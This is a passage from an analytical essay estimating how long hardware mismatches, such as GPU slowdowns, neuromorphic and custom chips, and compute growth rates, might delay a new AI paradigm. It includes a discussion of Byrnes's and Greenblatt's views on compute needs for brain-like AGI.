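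Etched also says its systems run Mamba, so the design may be less narrow than it sounds, but Mamba already runs well on GPUs. The chip should help with mixture-of-experts models and perhaps linear recurrence. Etched has published nothing to suggest that the chip would help with scattered sparsity, symbolic computation or weights that keep changing.

### Chips modelled on the brain

Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons more closely than GPUs do. Most communicate by spikes, brief signals that a neuron sends only when it is active, and each core stores the connections of its own neurons. They therefore suit networks that are both sparse and recurrent, the combination that GPUs handle worst. Some can also adjust connections while running, a form of continual learning.

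Intel's Loihi 2 chip, from 2021, holds up to a million neurons. In 2024 Intel put 1,152 of these chips into Hala Point, a research machine at Sandia National Laboratories with 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion connections. A network with 10^14 connections would need about 780 such machines, which would draw 2 million watts at Hala Point's maximum of 2,600 watts each. By comparison, 3,750 H100s at 700 watts each would draw 2.6 million watts. Intel says Hala Point can run at 20 times the speed of biological neurons, while the memory bandwidth of the H100s would in principle allow 42 times. GPU programs rarely get full bandwidth on scattered data, so the neuromorphic machines may do better in practice, but these figures do not suggest that they would be a thousand times better.

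Results vary widely between real tasks. Intel's 2021 survey of work on the first Loihi found little or no gain on ordinary feed-forward networks, but orders-of-magnitude gains in energy use and speed on some recurrent networks with sparse signals. In 2025 researchers ran a language model with 370 million weights on Loihi 2, after redesigning it to avoid matrix multiplication. In preliminary tests it produced up to three times as much text per second as transformers on a small edge GPU, using half the energy.

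SpiNNaker2, from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, has 152 small programmable cores per chip. In 2023 a team used it to run a small language model that predicted text as well as an LSTM. It used much less energy than a GPU processing one input at a time, though the gap would have been smaller if the GPU had processed inputs in large batches.

IBM's NorthPole, a chip for running trained networks, places memory beside computation, as the brain does, but does not use spikes. IBM reported in 2023 that NorthPole recognised 25 times as many images per joule as an Nvidia GPU made with a comparable manufacturing process, with one twenty-second of the delay. A year later, 16 NorthPole cards ran a language model with 3 billion weights at under a millisecond per token. These are IBM's own measurements, and the models were small enough to fit into on-chip memory.

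None of these chips has trained a leading model, partly because none was built for it. Training needs far more memory than running a finished network, and the chips have little to spare. Spikes also make training harder because a tiny change to a weight usually doesn't change whether a neuron fires, so the gradient is usually zero and doesn't show how to adjust the weight. Researchers get around this by training with smoothed approximations, mostly on GPUs, and then copying the finished network to the chip.

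The leading models are also a bad match for neuromorphic chips. Xu and colleagues conclude that the chips save energy only while activity stays sparse, and that converting a dense network to spikes tends to lose the sparsity. A company training a transformer therefore has no reason to buy them. If someone found a sparse, recurrent learning rule that worked, these chips would give designers a long head start, but there are far too few existing machines to train anything at the scale of a brain.

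### More money, better tools and full factories

Investors are much keener on unusual chips than they were in 2020. Graphcore, one of the best-funded AI chip start-ups of that time, raised about $700 million in total while it was independent. Etched raised as much in one round in August 2026, at a valuation of $21 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Inference chip startup Etched raises $700M more at $21B valuation*). Almost all of this money goes into running today's LLMs faster and more cheaply. A researcher with an idea for a recurrent model may benefit from the Groq 3, but only because serving chatbots also needs fast memory.

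AI is starting to speed up chip design. *Beacon* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used LLM agents to choose an accelerator's configuration by reading detailed reports from a simulator. In one example with 324 possible designs, the LLM found the best in 5 simulations, while a standard search method took 86. At half an hour per simulation, that saves about 40 hours, which is useful but small in a project that takes years. A simulator also does not test whether the factory's chips will work. If AI eventually halved the time for architecture, design and verification, the estimate of 20 to 66 months would fall only to 14 to 48 months, because the factory and the building work would take as long as before.

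The bottlenecks are now in those later stages. Patel and colleagues say that limited 3-nanometre capacity at TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer, is limiting accelerator production, and that HBM is also short. SK Hynix, the leading maker of HBM, said in October 2025 that it had already sold its entire 2026 output. The Groq 3 avoids both shortages because Samsung makes it on a 4-nanometre process and it needs no HBM. But Wang (2026) reports in *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3* that Samsung's 4-nanometre lines are now nearly full too, and that prices are rising.

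Start-ups have dealt with supply delays partly by taking investment from their suppliers. Samsung invested in Groq, and SK Hynix invested in Etched, according to Udinmwen's *Etched lands SK Hynix investment after betting on custom AI inference chips* (2026). A new company without such backers would wait longer. Delays can also have causes other than chip supply. Cerebras blames delays in its deliveries to OpenAI on shortages of land and power, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares surge as forecast raise, surprise profit ease AI spending worries* (2026).

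Scarcity should matter less for a demonstration than for large-scale use. An idea with a slowdown of 300 does not need the newest process. A chip with the right balance of memory and arithmetic could be five times slower than a modern one at everything else and still run the idea dozens of times faster than a GPU. Older factories have more spare capacity, and both Google's first TPU and Groq's first chip used older processes. Large volumes are also possible once a design works. Wang reports that Samsung starts about 10,000 wafers (discs of silicon) of Groq chips a month. If each yields 50 good chips, the 600,000 chips in the table would take about five weeks.

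### Two to five years

Once a lab is convinced that it needs a new chip, it can reasonably expect to wait two to five years to get it in useful volume, with three years as the central estimate. Etched took about three years to go from seed funding to its first racks. Finishing in two years requires a simple design, first silicon that works and a customer that already has the software, as Google did. One failed chip or a long queue for memory would push a project to five years or more.

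The TPU took 15 months, which is close to the minimum for a new design. A lab could get hardware sooner only if a chip already on sale suited the idea. The lab would then need months to write the software, and would also have to wait for the maker to find capacity. Cerebras already has too little capacity for the fast service that OpenAI wants to offer.

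## Estimating the delay in years

A slowdown turns into a delay when nobody can yet afford the extra compute. Labs get more compute every year, so one option is to wait. Suppose an idea would need as much compute as today's largest training run even if it ran at full speed. With a slowdown of *s* it needs *s* times as much. If available compute grows *g* times a year, the wait in years is

**wait = ln(*s*) / ln(*g*)**

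If compute grows fivefold each year, it grows 25-fold in two years and 125-fold in three. A 100-fold slowdown would therefore delay an idea by a little under three years.

### Which growth rate to use

According to statistics from the research group Epoch AI (*Trends in AI*, 2026), the compute used in the largest language-model training runs has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Much of this growth comes from spending, as training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year. Each year since 2023, a dollar has also bought 1.49 times as much chip performance as the year before. Multiplying these two rates gives 5.2, which is consistent with the reported growth in compute.

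Chip production is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from about 6 in 2023. The largest runs can outgrow chip production only while the top labs take a rising share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI, these labs still use a minority of the chips, but their growth could slow within a few years as their share rises. A lab that uses a tenth of the world's AI compute could grow fivefold a year for a little over three years before it needed the entire supply.

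Other growth rates apply to other cases. Slow memory holds up many unusual ideas, and for these the rate is the growth in the total memory bandwidth of AI chips, which has been 4.1-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A university group with a fixed budget benefits only from improvements in performance per dollar. The table gives the wait in years.

| What grows | Growth per year | Slowdown of 10 | Slowdown of 100 | Slowdown of 1,000 |
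|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5× | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| Total memory bandwidth | 4.1× | 1.6 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| Chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Performance per dollar | 1.49× | 5.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 |

These waits depend on growth continuing and on the slowdown staying the same on newer chips. Epoch AI expects its trends to hold through 2030, but several of the waits in the table run past that. The slowdown may also get worse, because newer GPUs have sped up matrix multiplication more than ordinary arithmetic.

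The assumption most likely to fail is that the idea needs a fixed number of operations. If the idea has to beat LLMs on an equal budget before anyone takes it seriously, growth in compute helps LLMs too, so waiting for more compute doesn't close the gap.

### Spare compute, kernels and chips

The wait is shorter if a lab will give the idea more compute than it would need at full speed. With *m* times as much, the wait falls to ln(*s*/*m*) / ln(*g*), and there is no wait when *m* is at least *s*.

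A better kernel or a new chip can also end the wait early. If it takes *T* years to make and reduces the slowdown to *s*′, the wait is *T* or ln(*s*′/*m*) / ln(*g*), whichever is longer. The lab can choose the quickest remedy. With no compute to spare, a chip project that takes three years is faster than waiting for compute to grow only if the slowdown is more than 125-fold when compute grows 5 times a year, or more than 16-fold when it grows 2.5 times a year.

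The central estimate for getting a new chip in useful volume was three years, but filling the largest data centres with it takes longer. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects this to be true even for Nvidia, which already has suppliers and customers. Nvidia has announced its Rubin Ultra system for 2027, but Nesov thinks companies will install only a fraction of the eventual number in 2028 and most of them by 2029.

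### Byrnes's case that the compute hardly matters

The formula assumes an idea that needs as much compute as the largest runs. Steven Byrnes thinks the next paradigm will need far less. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core, which LLMs lack. His evidence is the human cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that people use for everything from farming to rocket design. He expects a human-level AI of this kind could learn from scratch on about one gaming GPU, with a thousandth of the compute that labs used to train LLMs in 2022.

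Byrnes takes GPT-4, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, as his example from that year, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. Ten H100s at 80% of their peak would need 29 days for that, which roughly agrees with his expectation that researchers would use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. His estimate of "many months" on a single gaming card fits less well, because the same job would take over seven years at the speed he used elsewhere for an RTX 4090.

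Byrnes also thinks that getting from the first impressive results to an AI far better than people at nearly everything would take very little work, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years, and at most two years. When a reader asked whether a new paradigm might need new hardware, he replied that GPUs would not be the best possible chips but would be good enough after some work on the software. He noted that GPUs were originally made for graphics and that people already use them to run many algorithms other than deep neural networks.

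Hardware could still cause a long delay, because the 0 to 30 person-years start late. Byrnes says that most of the work comes earlier, while the new approach is obscure and LLMs are better at everything it can do. He expects researchers to fix the software during that stage. The adoption lag includes this stage, when a bad fit with GPUs would do the most harm. Byrnes thinks the researchers who matter then are people who work with toy models and publish their code. They have much less compute than a large lab and are less able to absorb a slowdown.

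Another reader expected that programmers could translate any new design into a form that runs well on GPUs, but thought somebody would have to think of this extra step and carry it out. The reader thought the step might take years if the first version ran badly enough.

### What a human lifetime of computation costs

A commenter in the same discussion said that a larger run, with the roughly 3 × 10^23 operations of a human lifetime, now costs about $200,000 and would cost about $30,000 in five years.

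The price is reasonable. At 80% of its peak, an H100 needs about 105,000 hours for 3 × 10^23 operations. The engineer who priced a brain-sized machine estimates that a GPU costs around $50,000 with its supporting infrastructure. Spread over three years, that is $1.90 an hour, so the run costs about $200,000, plus a few per cent for electricity. The forecast is also reasonable, since a price that fell by a factor of 1.49 each year would reach $27,000 after five years.

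If the slowdown is 1,000-fold, the same run costs $200 million. It would use as much computing capacity as 3 × 10^26 operations of dense matrix multiplication, less than the 5 × 10^26 that Epoch AI gives for Grok 4, the largest run on its list. The largest known data centre, equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, could finish the run in three days if the work split perfectly between its chips. A large lab can pay for this but a university cannot, and a group that can spend $200,000 would have to wait 17 years for prices to fall far enough.

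If Byrnes's lower figure is right, the training run costs about $13,000 at full speed and $13 million with a 1,000-fold slowdown. He predicts that tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train such an AI. With the slowdown, probably only large companies, governments and the best-funded start-ups could afford to.

### Replies to Byrnes

Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that people will first build a worse version of any new paradigm. That version might need a thousand times more compute than a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and somebody would build it on a huge cluster more than a year before anyone could reach that level on a gaming GPU. He gave about a 3% chance that a small team with fewer than 32 H100s would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence within two weeks, before some larger group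 had built powerful AI.

Greenblatt's reply to Byrnes is about how suddenly AGI might arrive, but it matters more for the hardware question than Byrnes's original argument does. An early algorithm's inefficiency is multiplied by its slowdown on GPUs. An early version that needs a thousand human lifetimes of computation costs $200 million at full speed. With a slowdown of 100, it costs $20 billion and uses 60 times the compute of Grok 4. Waiting for compute to grow 60-fold takes 2.5 years if it grows 5 times a year and 4.5 years if it grows 2.5 times a year. Greenblatt expects labs to scale up quickly if the data centres for LLMs are still available, but this helps only to the extent that the new algorithm runs well in them.

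He also doubted that a simple core means quick development. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, yet LLMs took years of research. Another commenter suggested that the brain's algorithm might combine something like 20 separate innovations, each hard to find, and that someone who had found only some of them might have an AGI that was extremely expensive to run. Byrnes answered that a partial version would do nothing that LLMs can't already do, so people would notice the new paradigm only when it was nearly complete.

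A third critic thought that the brain's many long-distance connections were essential and that nobody with one or two GPUs would get far. The critic said it would take 5,000 GPUs to match the rate at which the brain passes signals along its connections. This figure came from a chatbot and the critic had not checked it, but it is not far from the 3,750 H100s needed to store a brain-sized network.

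Greenblatt's assumption is the safer one. Early versions of algorithms usually waste a lot of compute, and Byrnes's estimate depends on his own theory of what the brain computes, which nobody has turned into a working system. Byrnes has since argued that LLMs became more efficient largely because they depend on huge amounts of data and compute, so a brain-like AI would have no similarly long series of improvements to make. If he is right, labs could afford enough compute to make up for almost any slowdown discussed here.

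### Whether labs would pay for a rival method

Labs that can afford to test an alternative may still choose not to. Alexander expects them to avoid risky alternatives while LLMs keep improving, and Byrnes agrees that a new paradigm will struggle to attract money and attention until it can do something LLMs can't.

A slowdown makes this worse by making each test more expensive. Suppose a lab values a successful new paradigm at $10 billion and could test an idea for $1 million at full speed. The test is worth running if the idea has more than a 0.01% chance of success. With a 300-fold slowdown, the test costs $300 million and the chance must exceed 3%. Few unproven ideas deserve that much confidence, and researchers who believe in one will struggle to persuade a sceptical manager.

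Two things help shorten the delay. Epoch AI reported in March 2026 that final training runs account for a minority of labs' spending on research compute, so a lab could give an idea 1% of its research compute without taking any from its next big model. Greenblatt also expects people to combine early versions of a new paradigm with LLMs, which would give labs a reason to fund it while LLMs are still improving. But the combination has to run at a tolerable speed. If a new component does 1% of a model's operations and runs them 300 times slower, the whole model becomes four times slower. At 0.1%, it becomes 1.3 times slower.

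Labs' incentives would change if LLMs stopped improving. A lab that raised an idea's share of compute from 1% to 50% would increase the idea's compute 50-fold, equivalent to 2.4 years of growth at 5 times a year, or 4.3 years at 2.5 times a year. This is a good reason to expect a shorter delay after a stall, and it supports Alexander's argument, but this shift would not help an idea that the lab had rejected years earlier.

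### An idea that programmers can rewrite

Suppose AGI needs a new kind of recurrent network. The first version, built from a framework's standard operations, has a slowdown of 100. A good kernel would cut that to 3. At full speed, the idea would need a tenth of the compute in the lab's largest training run, and the lab is willing to use up to one whole run's worth.

Without the kernel, the idea needs ten runs' worth of compute, and the lab waits 1.4 years at the faster growth rate or 2.5 years at the slower one. With the kernel, it needs 0.3 of a run, and the lab can start as soon as the programmers finish writing it. Assuming that takes 3 to 12 months, the delay is **about six months**.

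The estimate depends on how much compute the lab will commit to the idea. If it commits only a hundredth of the compute for a training run, the idea needs 30 times more than it gets, even with the kernel, and the wait is 2.1 to 3.7 years. Linear recurrent networks already ran well on GPUs and still took three or four years to reach medium scale, so for ideas of this kind the hardware probably adds a little to a delay caused mostly by other factors.

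### A sparse idea that needs the largest runs

Now suppose the ingredient is a network with scattered connections that change as it learns. It uses each weight once per read, so its slowdown is about 300, and it needs as many operations as today's largest run. Better kernels cut the slowdown by a factor of four, the top of the usual range for published gains from sparse software. A new chip takes three years and leaves a slowdown of 10. The table gives the delay in years for three growth rates.

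| | 5× a year | 4.1× a year | 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, with existing kernels | 3.5 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Wait, with better kernels | 2.7 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| Build a new chip | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The last row is optimistic because it assumes that the lab can buy the new chip in the same quantities as GPUs. If Nesov is right about how long it takes to reach those quantities, the chip route could take up to five years. The row also assumes that the lab commits to a chip on the day somebody finds the idea, which no lab would do without a convincing demonstration. A reasonable estimate is **three to five years**. Better kernels probably matter as much as the chip. Chips already on sale with very fast memory, such as Cerebras's, could shorten the time to a demonstration but not the time to a run of this size.

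If the network learns as much from each experience as a person does, a lab could train a brain-sized network in about six months on 3,750 H100s, which would cost about $31 million at $1.90 an hour. That is a lot for a research project, but a big lab could pay it without waiting. A sparse idea would therefore be delayed by years only if it also needs a lot of data, or if its early versions are as inefficient as Greenblatt expects.

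### An idea that failed its first tests

The formula assumes that somebody is waiting to run an idea, so it does not apply to ideas that people have dismissed. The delay for a dismissed idea depends on how often people try it again and how likely each attempt is to succeed.

The university group in the earlier example had a 14% chance of success with slow software and a 64% chance with a better kernel. If groups try at a steady rate and each has the same chance, these are the median waits in years before one succeeds:

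| | Slow tests (14% per attempt) | Better kernel (64% per attempt) |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt a year | 4.6 | 0.7 |
| One attempt every three years | 13.8 | 2.0 |

A real idea would probably take longer to succeed than a steady rate of attempts would imply, because each published failure discourages the next group from trying. After a success, the lab still has to write better kernels or wait for compute, which adds between six months and several years.

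The delays in the few historical cases are in the same range or longer, at eight years for large nonlinear recurrent networks and more than 20 for neural networks that recognise images. These cases leave out ideas that nobody ever revived, so they probably understate the typical delay.

**Two to five years** seems a fair central guess for how long an idea dismissed today would wait for a successful retest, though some ideas could wait more than ten. AI that writes kernels could cut the wait to under a year if people use it on ideas that failed before, and not only on the operations that labs already care about.

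### Which inputs matter most

For an idea that people believe in, the delay depends most on how much computation the idea needs at full speed. Byrnes estimates 2 × 10^22 operations, but an early version a thousand times less efficient than a human lifetime would need 3 × 10^26. That is 15,000 times as many, equal to 6 years of growth at 5 times a year or 10.5 years at 2.5 times a year.

The share of its compute budget that a lab is willing to divert can affect the delay more than the slowdown or the growth rate. Diverting 1% instead of 50% adds 2.4 to 4.3 years. Raising the slowdown from 15 times, for a program that keeps its data in the cache but can't use the Tensor Cores, to 300 times, for one that reads each weight once, adds 1.9 to 3.3 years. The growth rate matters about as much as the slowdown. Halving it from 5 to 2.5 times a year adds about two years to the wait for the sparse idea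 with better kernels.

These numbers matter little for a dismissed idea until someone tries it again. If attempts drop from one a year to one every three years, the wait triples. A kernel that makes the attempts fair cuts the wait to about a seventh.
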